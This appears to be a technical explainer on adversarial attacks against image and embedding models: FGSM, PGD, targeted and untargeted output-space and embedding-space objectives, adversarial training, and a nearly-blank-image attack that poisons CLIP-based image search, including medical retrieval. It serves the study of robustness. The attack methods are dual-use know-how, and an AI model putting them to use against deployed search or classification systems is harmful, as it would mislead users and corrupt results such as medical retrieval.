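# Output-space and embedding-space adversarial attacks: what each assumes and how robustness to them compares

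## Classifiers, embeddings and small adversarial changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting the pixel values by about one step on the 256-step scale used to store them, a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech recognition, malware detection and text. Some study the problem because real attackers exist, others because the worst case a deliberate attacker can find limits how bad an error can arise by chance.

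Most of this work judges a change to the input by its effect on the model's final answer. But a classifier computes that answer in stages, and an attacker can equally target an intermediate stage. Output-space attacks target the final answer, while embedding-space attacks target an intermediate representation. The limits on the attacker, the search procedure and the method of training against the attack are nearly the same for both, but the search optimizes a different quantity in each.

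### Encoder and head

A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a golden retriever has three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 150,528 numbers, x. The classifier's encoder, f, does most of the computing and turns x into a much shorter list, perhaps a thousand numbers long, called the embedding, z = f(x). The individual numbers in the embedding may not mean anything to a person, but training tends to give photographs with similar content similar embeddings. The head, h, turns the embedding into a prediction. It is often a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each category and picks the category with the largest sum, here "golden retriever". The whole classifier is h(f(x)).

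Some encoders produce a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image, instead of a single vector. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) divide their classifiers in the same way in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. Their input is a spectrogram (a picture of sound by time and frequency), and their embedding is a grid.

A network can in principle be cut at any layer, but it is usually cut where the reusable part ends, and reuse is the main reason the cut matters. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a family of image encoders at Meta on images without labels, the largest with seven billion parameters. They then froze the encoder (stopped changing its weights) and used it for object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and other tasks. One pass through the encoder can serve several tasks at once,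 which saves a lot of computation. *Dithering Defense* (2026) puts classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval on top of DINOv2, an earlier encoder of this kind, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) starts from the same practice in speech.

The people who train a head often had no part in training the encoder, and the encoder's developers cannot know which heads will later be trained on it, which complicates any defence. For example, PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, contains a frozen image encoder. *Dithering Defense* points out that hardening this encoder by adversarial training would require retraining the entire model around it.

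### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to accompany every such claim with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Embedding-space attacks come in the same two forms, but they aim to move the embedding instead of causing a wrong answer.

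Researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, written ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values by the full amount. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry, ignoring sign. Another common budget limits ‖δ‖₂, the overall length of the change, which allows a few large alterations or many small ones.

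Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why changing each pixel by 3% can have such a large effect. Suppose all 150,528 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, shifts the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.12, because they mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for small changes to add up in the same way. The reasoning applies to both embeddings and final scores, since both are sums over very many inputs.

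Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly. A real attacker may rotate a picture or put a sticker on an object, and has no reason to respect a per-pixel limit. They argue that the budget still makes it possible to define and measure robustness, and that a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail realistic ones.

A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute how any internal quantity responds to a change in any pixel. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the winning label. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a range of gray-box attackers between the two, including one who knows the feature representation a system uses. Someone who has downloaded a public encoder but has never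 seen the head built on it is in roughly this position. Evaluations normally assume white-box access because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse.

### One step, then many

Let J(x′) be the quantity the attacker wants to maximize when the model receives x′ in place of x. For an output-space attack, J is typically the classification loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. For an embedding-space attack, it measures how far the embedding has moved. The search procedure is the same for either choice of J, provided that J has a usable gradient.

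The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step. The attacker runs the model on x and computes the gradient of J with respect to the input, ∇J(x), which gives for each pixel value the rate at which J would rise if that value rose. Only the signs matter after that. Every value with a positive gradient goes up by the full budget, and every value with a negative gradient goes down by it:

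x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

If J were linear in the input, no change within a per-pixel budget could do better, for the same reason as in the linear model above. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide to J eight steps away, and a single large step can overshoot or go in an unhelpful direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

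x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t))) )

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) moves up the gradient when the attacker wants to increase J. The projection, Π, replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping any value that has changed by more than the budget. In the earlier example, the red value is 120; here the budget is 8 and each step is 2. PGD starts at a random point within the budget, say 125. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which is out of bounds, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the gradient is then negative because the other pixels have also changed, the next step takes the value to 126. FGSM would have moved the value to 128 or 112 in a single step and stopped.

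With the classification loss, the random start mainly guards against an unlucky region around x. With a smooth embedding distance, such as squared Euclidean distance, an attacker who started exactly at x would have no direction to follow, because the distance there is zero, its minimum, and so the gradient is also zero.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted input, because J has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture was somewhat optimistic. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss.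 When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein's attack, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. They tested it on more than 50 published models, and in all but a very few cases accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. For 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

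### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the developer looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the classification loss and y the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the result. In practice the developer takes a batch of images, attacks each of them using the model as it currently stands, adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images with their correct labels, and moves to the next batch. The attacks have to be computed afresh each time because the model keeps changing.

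Both halves of the formula can take other contents. In embedding-space adversarial training, the inner step looks for the input whose embedding moves furthest.

Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained against FGSM, cut a network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and show no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD avoids this but takes more computation. With seven attack steps per image, each update of the weights needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinarily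 trained ones, matching architectures as closely as published figures allowed, and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the budget.

### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget has altered each one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) includes both the attack and the budget in its formula for robust accuracy. Even at a fixed budget, the score depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and tested it at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

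Those last three figures differ only in the effort put into the search. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

Models have improved a good deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The choice of attack now matters less for the best models, though not for all of them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at the smaller budget of 4/255. A large Swin transformer scores 79.7% on clean images, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ResNet-101, an older design, scores 46.5% under the same PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

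### Measuring how far an embedding has moved

Computing robust accuracy requires labels and a classification head. An encoder by itself has neither, so its robustness has to be expressed as a distance between the embedding z of the original input and the embedding z′ of the altered one. Two measures of this distance are common.

Euclidean distance, ‖z − z′‖₂, is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity, (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖), compares only their directions. It is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths, and it runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

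Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank the same changes differently. Moving an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) covers a Euclidean distance of 5 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1, because only the embedding's length has changed. Moving it to (4, 3) covers only about 1.4 but lowers the similarity to 0.96. Whether either move changes the predicted category depends on the head. A head that only compares weighted sums, with no constants added, picks the same category for (6, 8) as for (3, 4), so an attack that maximises Euclidean distance may use up its perturbation budget stretching the embedding without changing the category. When all embeddings have length 1, the two measures rank changes the same way, because the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

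### Two meanings of "transfer"

Robustness transfer is the extent to which a model trained against one kind of attack also resists another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers against one of five kinds of change, such as per-pixel changes or elastic warping of the picture, and tested each classifier against all five. Training against strong warping generally raised accuracy under strong warping and lowered it under every other kind of attack. They found this effect only because they tested a wide range of limits on the size of the change. Their study varied the kinds of change an attacker may make, whereas a comparison of output-space and embedding-space attacks keeps those fixed and varies the attacker's objective. Their result is therefore a warning that robustness may not transfer between output-space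 and embedding-space attacks, but it does not establish whether it does.

An adversarial attack transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker without access to the target can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and try the result on the target. This worked less well than a direct attack against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when seven-step PGD was computed on the network itself, 64.2% when it was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without adversarial training. The last figure is only slightly below the network's accuracy on unmodified images.

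Public encoders make the attacker's task easier because the substitute and the target share most of their parts. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads the encoder, makes adversarial inputs using it alone, and uses them against any classifier built on it, even if the classifier's builder has since adjusted the encoder's weights.

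## The four attack objectives and what each assumes

Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs whatever quantity J the attacker supplies. As before, x′ is the altered input, y its correct label and L the classification loss, while d stands for a distance between embeddings. An attacker with a particular result in mind also picks a wrong label t to aim for, or an embedding z* to imitate. The four standard choices of J are:

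- Untargeted output-space attack: J(x′) = L(h(f(x′)), y)
- Targeted output-space attack: J(x′) = −L(h(f(x′)), t)
- Untargeted embedding-space attack: J(x′) = d(f(x′), f(x))
- Targeted embedding-space attack: J(x′) = −d(f(x′), z*)

The minus signs turn gradient ascent into descent, so a targeted attacker lowers the loss on the chosen label or the distance to the chosen embedding. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) defines all four attacks with the same sign step and projection. Heinrich and colleagues study all but the targeted output-space attack, and they also use one update rule for all three.

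The head h and the labels appear only in the first two formulas. Most of the differences in what the attacker must know follow from that.

### One photograph, four results

We can work through the earlier golden retriever example by hand if the encoder's embedding has only two numbers. The original photograph's embedding is (2, 1). The head's scores for its three categories are the first number for "golden retriever", the second for "Labrador", and minus the first for "cat". To get probabilities, the head raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The loss on a label is minus the logarithm of that label's probability, so raising the loss lowers the probability. The attacker also has a cat photograph with embedding (−2, −1).

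A real budget permits an enormous number of altered images. Suppose here that it permits only four, A to D.

| Version | Embedding | Golden retriever | Labrador | Cat | Distance from the original | Distance from the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0 | 4.47 |
| A | (0, 3) | 5% | 91% | 5% | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| B | (−1, −2) | 11% | 4% | 84% | 4.24 | 1.41 |
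| C | (6, 4) | 88% | 12% | 0% | 5.00 | 9.43 |
| D | (−1, −1) | 11% | 11% | 79% | 3.61 | 1.00 |

Each objective leads to a different version. The untargeted output-space attacker takes A, where the correct label has its lowest probability. This attacker accepts any wrong label, and Labrador was the easiest to reach. The targeted output-space attacker, whose chosen label is "cat", takes B.

The untargeted embedding-space attacker picks C because it is furthest from the original in Euclidean distance. The classifier still predicts "golden retriever", with more confidence than before. The targeted embedding-space attacker picks D, the version closest to the cat photograph. The head then outputs "cat", although the attacker never used the head. The probability of "cat" is a little lower for D than for B because the attacker chose D for its similarity to one particular cat rather than for the highest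 cat score.

### What each attacker needs, and what counts as success

| Objective | The attacker needs | Success | Examples of systems at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted output | Encoder, head, correct label | Any wrong label | Malware detectors, content filters |
| Targeted output | Encoder, head, chosen label | The chosen label | Classifiers where one particular error pays, such as "approved" |
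| Untargeted embedding | Encoder | A large enough movement | Image search, duplicate detection, face matching |
| Targeted embedding | Encoder, target embedding | Close enough to the target | Face verification, image search, private classifiers on public encoders |

The table covers only attackers who use gradients. An attacker who lacks the correct label can usually substitute the model's own answer on the unaltered input. Lacking the head is a greater obstacle, because someone who has downloaded a public encoder but cannot see the head a company has built on it can carry out only the two embedding-space attacks directly.

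An attack on a label succeeds if the label changes, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that an embedding has no such natural cut-off. A Euclidean distance of 5 may be large for one encoder and small for another. For untargeted attacks, they therefore compare how far the embedding moves with the distances between the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs of images. A score of 99% means that the embedding moved at least as far as the distance between 99% of those pairs. For targeted attacks, they divide the distance to the target after the attack by the distance before it. Version D scores 1.00/4.47, or 0.22. Both measures allow comparisons between encoders, but they do not involve a head, so they do not show whether a prediction would change.

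Some systems already have a cut-off for embedding distance. A face-verification system, for example, typically accepts two photographs as the same person when their embeddings are closer than a fixed threshold. In that field, dodging (no longer matching oneself) corresponds to the untargeted embedding-space attack, and impersonation (matching someone else) corresponds to the targeted one.

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) covers both dodging and impersonation for an attacker without gradients. The attacker starts from an image that already succeeds, which is a random image for dodging or the target person's photograph for impersonation. The attacker then moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the attack still succeeds. So white-box access to the encoder makes these attacks easier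 but is not always essential.

### Why several targeted attacks can find more than an untargeted one

An untargeted output-space attacker accepts any wrong label. With a perfect search, an untargeted attack would be easier than a targeted one, because every image that produces a chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success. But a gradient search is imperfect and can move towards a wrong label that it cannot reach.

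*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) gives an example with a single number as input and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. Raising the input brings the score of class 1 closer to that of class 0, but never past it within the perturbation budget. Lowering the input takes the score of class 2 past that of class 0. The untargeted attacker tries to increase the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. From a random start above the original input, the attacker raises the input until it reaches the edge of the budget, where the classifier is still right. This happens from half of all starts, so an attacker with two tries succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who uses one try on each wrong class always succeeds, because the try aimed at class 2 lowers the input from any starting point. In a harder version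 of the example, the untargeted attacker succeeds only 25% of the time.

The same thing happens with any linear classifier. The difference between one wrong score and the correct score is a linear function of the input, so climbing it always leads to its highest permitted point. The margin loss takes the largest of these differences at each point, which creates separate peaks with valleys between them. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and an ordinary per-pixel budget, one targeted run per wrong class always finds the worst permitted input.

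They also generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. When an error existed, the untargeted attacker found it 96.16% of the time with two tries. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, it succeeded 92.39% of the time. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so untargeted attacks are at the greatest disadvantage against the models that most need careful testing. The proof does not apply to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where the ordinary untargeted attack does better.

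Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on real networks when they designed AutoAttack, and chose targeted versions for two of its four component attacks. In one test, they ran their improved PGD untargeted from five random starts, then ran it once against each of nine wrong classes. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes. For ImageNet, which has 999, they used the nine with the highest scores on the original image.

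The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 46.03% to 44.28%. For another CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 48.41% to 35.93%, so the untargeted attack had missed failures on about one in eight test images.

Some of the targeted attack's advantage may come from using nine runs rather than five. But Gowal and colleagues gave both kinds of attack the same amount of computation and still found the targeted runs stronger overall. The exception in both studies is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein's targeted runs were weaker on six of nine MNIST networks, by at most 1.4 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to 88.36% with targeted runs and to 88.21% with a well-tuned untargeted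 attack.

The choice of loss can matter even more than the choice of target. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss, with a ratio:

−(s_y − highest wrong score) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

Here s_y is the score of the correct label, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither the classifier's answers nor this ratio, but it can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against an attack using cross-entropy, 44.50% against an untargeted attack using the ratio, and 41.16% against targeted attacks using a version of the ratio adapted to a chosen class. Changing the loss thus accounts for about 35 points of the 38.5-point drop in measured robustness.

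*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares three losses and concludes that none is reliable enough alone. Switching from cross-entropy to one of the other two during a single attack lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss. A claim of output-space robustness therefore depends on which losses and target classes the evaluators tried.

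### Starting an untargeted embedding-space attack

A random start can send an output-space attack in the wrong direction, but an untargeted embedding-space attack has to start somewhere other than the original image x. The squared Euclidean distance has zero gradient at x, so PGD started there never changes the image. Cosine distance has the same problem because x is its minimum too. The gradient of plain Euclidean distance does not exist at x because the distance has a sharp point there, like the graph of |a| at a = 0, and software may return zero or an error value.

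Any small displacement from the original image is enough to start the search. Suppose an encoder multiplies a single pixel value by 3. If the pixel changes by δ, the squared distance is 9δ² and its gradient is 18δ, which is zero at the original image. At δ = 0.001 the gradient is still just 0.018, but PGD uses only its sign, so the attacker takes a full step. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add a small perturbation in their one-step attack for this reason, and start their PGD attack at a random point within the budget. The other three objectives generally don't have this problem, because the original image is not normally a point where the loss is flat or the distance to the target is zero.

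The starting point also affects where the attack ends. From δ = −0.001, the same one-pixel attacker would decrease δ instead of increasing it. In a real encoder, the two directions may lead to very different distances, so it makes sense to repeat the attack from several starting points and keep the result with the largest distance.

Random starts do not suit every attack on embeddings. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) considers an attacker who wants to reorder certain search results while keeping the query near its original position. This attacker does better to start from the unaltered query, because a random start can move the query's embedding far away, and the optimization must then bring it back and may get stuck on the way.

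### The origin of the targeted embedding-space attack

The targeted version goes back to Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Until then, research on adversarial images had concentrated on wrong labels. Sabour and colleagues instead took two photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source until its internal representation resembled the guide's:

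minimise ‖f_k(x′) − f_k(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < 10/255

Here x is the source, x_g is the guide and f_k gives the output of layer k. They solved this with a general-purpose optimisation routine instead of PGD, but the objective is the fourth in the list above.

In the first test they drew 100 random pairs of source and guide images from ImageNet and attacked a late layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The objective contained no label, yet CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the source's. On other networks the figure was between 97% and 100%. When they tried the altered images on networks other than the ones they were made for, an average of 54% still fooled the classifier, though it usually gave them a label other than the guide's.

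They also compared these images with ones made by an output-space attack. The output-space attack produced embeddings away from those of ordinary photographs, while the embeddings from their own attack looked like normal members of the guide's neighbourhood. For 71 of 100 pairs on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. A defence that looks for odd embeddings would therefore find little evidence of this attack.

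Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly. Sabour and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image and attacking that instead. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, whereas attacking the real network cut the distance to 50% or less at all but the earliest layers. Near-linearity therefore does not obviously explain this attack.

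They then attacked an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. With orthonormal initialization, a common way of drawing the weights, the attack cut the distance at the late layer to about 12% of its original value, the same as in the trained network. Part of the weakness may lie in the architecture. The result also means that closeness to a guide carries no meaning by itself, since an untrained network has learned nothing about what the guide shows.

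The attack was less successful on handwritten digits and very small photographs, where Sabour and colleagues often had to raise the perturbation limit until traces of the guide image became visible.

### Choices that an embedding objective forces

An output-space attacker can use the label and a standard loss, but an embedding-space attacker has to choose which layer to attack, how to summarise its activations, how to measure distance and what to aim at.

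How closely an attack can match the guide depends heavily on the layer. With a budget of 10/255, Sabour and colleagues' attack reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value at CaffeNet's late layer, but only to 66% at its second convolutional layer, close to the input. Late layers are easier to manipulate and are also the ones other systems usually use. An attacker who knows which layer feeds the head or the search index will normally choose that one. An evaluator who tests a different layer may find a weakness that no deployed system has, or miss one that a deployed system does have.

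If the encoder produces a grid of vectors, the attacker can average them into one pooled vector or compare them position by position. Suppose an attack swaps the embeddings of a picture's two patches, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so the pooled distance is zero, but the vector at each position has rotated by 90 degrees. The attack would not change the output of a head that uses only the average, but it would make a head that labels each patch get both wrong.

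Heinrich and colleagues use an 8-by-19 grid of vectors for their bird-sound classifiers. Their untargeted attack maximises the average cosine distance over all 152 positions, while their targeted attacks on learned prototypes count only the best-matching position.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can determine whether an attack changes the prediction. In the worked example, the untargeted attacker who used Euclidean distance chose C, which left the prediction unchanged. C's cosine distance from the original is only 0.01, because its embedding mostly got longer. D's is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2, and its label does change. Heinrich and colleagues treat negative cosine similarities as zero, which caps the distance at 1. B and D would then tie, and an attacker would gain nothing by turning an embedding more than 90 degrees from the original.

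Cosine distance is the natural choice against a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity. But it ignores changes in the embedding's length, which can matter if the head responds to length as well as direction. The chosen distance may also be a poor measure of similarity at the attacked layer. When Sabour and colleagues retrained CaffeNet to recognise photographic styles, their attack on the late layer often failed, although the same attack on the class scores worked easily. They suggested that Euclidean distance at that layer no longer measured similarity well.

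Finally, the attacker needs a target embedding. The simplest is the embedding of another photograph, as in the original attack. A class prototype, such as the average embedding of fifty photographs of spaniels, represents the category instead of one picture. CLIP's image and text encoders are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the target can be a sentence's embedding, and the attacker then needs no example image.

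Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, found that captions were the easiest targets to reach on CLIP and that individual photographs were substantially harder. They suggest that a caption corresponds to a broader region of embedding space than a single photograph does. A model's resistance to one kind of target may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

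### Harm without a predicted label

An image search engine typically embeds the query and returns the stored images with the most similar embeddings. It uses no head and predicts no label, so output-space robustness in the usual sense is not defined for it. An untargeted attack can still make a picture disappear from searches that should find it, and a targeted attack can place a picture at the top of unrelated searches.

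Gupta and colleagues showed the second kind of harm with nearly blank images. They started with a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels and a target embedding. At each step they picked one of the 150,528 colour values at random, proposed a new value for it, and kept the change only if the cosine similarity to the target rose. After 50,000 proposals, they had changed an average of only 0.29% of the values for CLIP, or about 440.

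They made one such image for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, aiming at captions of the form "a photo of a …". In 94.1% of cases, the image was closer to its intended caption than to any of the other 999. The images' average similarity to their captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same categories. The same number of random edits produced matches near chance level, so the matches came from the search rather than from the specks alone. DINOv3, which has no text encoder, was also vulnerable. With averaged photographs as targets, the nearly blank images were closest to their intended category in 85.8% of cases.

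Gupta and colleagues then added the 1,000 CLIP images to collections of real photographs and searched with the category captions. The planted image came first in 54.8% of searches among 50,000 photographs and in 32.1% among 1.28 million, where the planted images made up less than 0.1% of the collection. The attacker did not change the encoder or any of the existing photographs.

A medical test used BiomedCLIP, an encoder of the same type for medical images and text. In a collection of 500 chest X-rays with their radiology reports, a nearly blank image matched the report better than the patient's own X-ray did in 91.2% of cases. In a second collection, with captions from published articles, the figure was 55.2%. Gupta and colleagues also examined a case in which the search passed only its top result to a model that answers questions about images. The model's output correctly stated that the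 image had no diagnostic content, but the model could not assess the real X-ray because the search had not passed it on. This is one illustrative example, so it does not show how often such failures would occur in practice.

The method has the same objective as the targeted embedding-space attack, but it differs from PGD in two ways. The attacker needs only similarity scores, not gradients or weights. The attack also starts from a blank canvas instead of changing a real photograph within a fixed budget, so the results do not measure how well CLIP or DINOv3 withstands small changes to ordinary pictures. They show that a high similarity score does not guarantee that an image contains what the query describes.

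To use this attack in practice, an attacker must be able to add images to the collection and get similarity scores from the encoder or a copy of it. Images made for one encoder rarely worked on another, even between two versions of CLIP. Compression, cropping, blurring and resizing also weakened them, so a service that processes uploads in these ways would probably make many of them ineffective. The service could also check for nearly blank images, although an attacker who knew about the check could start from a canvas with more on it. Of the starting canvases tested, white worked best, black worked less well, and dense random noise almost eliminated the effect.

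## Changing the input versus changing the representation directly

The attackers so far have changed only the input, even when their aim was to move an embedding. But some researchers also use "embedding-space attack", "latent attack" or "representation-space attack" for a different procedure. The attacker leaves the photograph unchanged, lets the encoder compute z = f(x), and adds a change r to z, so that the head computes h(f(x) + r). This is a direct representation perturbation, or an activation edit for short.

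What an attacker optimises and where the attacker intervenes are separate choices:

| | Aim: change the prediction | Aim: move the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | Output-space attack | Embedding-space attack |
| Change the activations | Most activation edits | Trivial |

The last combination is trivial because an attacker who is allowed to add 0.1 to every number in an embedding can move it by that amount without any search. Most studies of activation edits therefore choose r for its effect on the output. Such an edit differs from an embedding-space attack in both its goal and where it is applied.

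An attack's name can be misleading about whether it changes the input or the representation. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) describes changes to images, chosen for their effect on an intermediate layer. These changes transfer well between models.

### Two extra assumptions

An activation edit requires write access to the model while it runs. Someone who has downloaded a public encoder can work out a harmful edit on their own copy, but to use it against a company's classifier they would have to change activations inside the company's system. An attacker with that much control could often overwrite the prediction itself.

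The edit may also produce activations that no permitted input could produce. In the golden retriever example, the original embedding was (2, 1) and version C's was (6, 4), which the head still labelled "golden retriever". If the pixel budget permits only C, no input attack can change the label. But an attacker who can change each number in the embedding by 1 can set it to (1, 2), and the head will assign "Labrador" a 71% probability. The head has a weakness at (1, 2), but nobody can exploit it with a permitted photograph.

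Some activations cannot be reached by changing pixels, however large the change. Many layers end by replacing negative values with zero, so an edit that pushes one of those values below zero creates a state that no image produces. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, because the mapping from one layer to the next does not usually cover all possible values. For language models, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector to the activations almost surely yields a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. An attack that succeeds by editing activations therefore does not imply that the model is vulnerable to prompts.

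Researchers recognised both assumptions early in work on text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained classifiers on perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the start of the network. They observed that a perturbed vector corresponds to no word and that an adversary presumably cannot reach that layer. They therefore proposed the method only as regularisation (a way to make a model generalise better), not as a defence. In its best form, it cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

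### How large an edit to allow

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a budget of 8/255 means the same thing for every classifier, but activations have no such range. Doubling every number in the embedding and halving the head's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but halves the effect of an edit of a given size. A model trained against edits can therefore learn to scale up its embeddings and appear robust without improving. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the word embeddings to a standard scale.

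Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, took the scale from input attacks instead. They attacked the pixels, recorded the largest change in any single activation at layer i, averaged this over the test images, and set the layer's budget in proportion:

ε_i ∝ average over x of ‖f_i(x′) − f_i(x)‖∞

Here f_i(x) is the output of layer i, and x′ is the attacked image. The rule bases the budget on changes that real inputs cause, but it still permits much larger changes than those inputs can produce. Suppose an input attack shifts one of a layer's 1,000 activations by 0.4 and the other 999 by 0.05. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an edit may shift all 1,000 by 0.4, each in its most harmful direction. The edit's Euclidean length is then about 12.6, compared with 1.6 for the input attack's shift.

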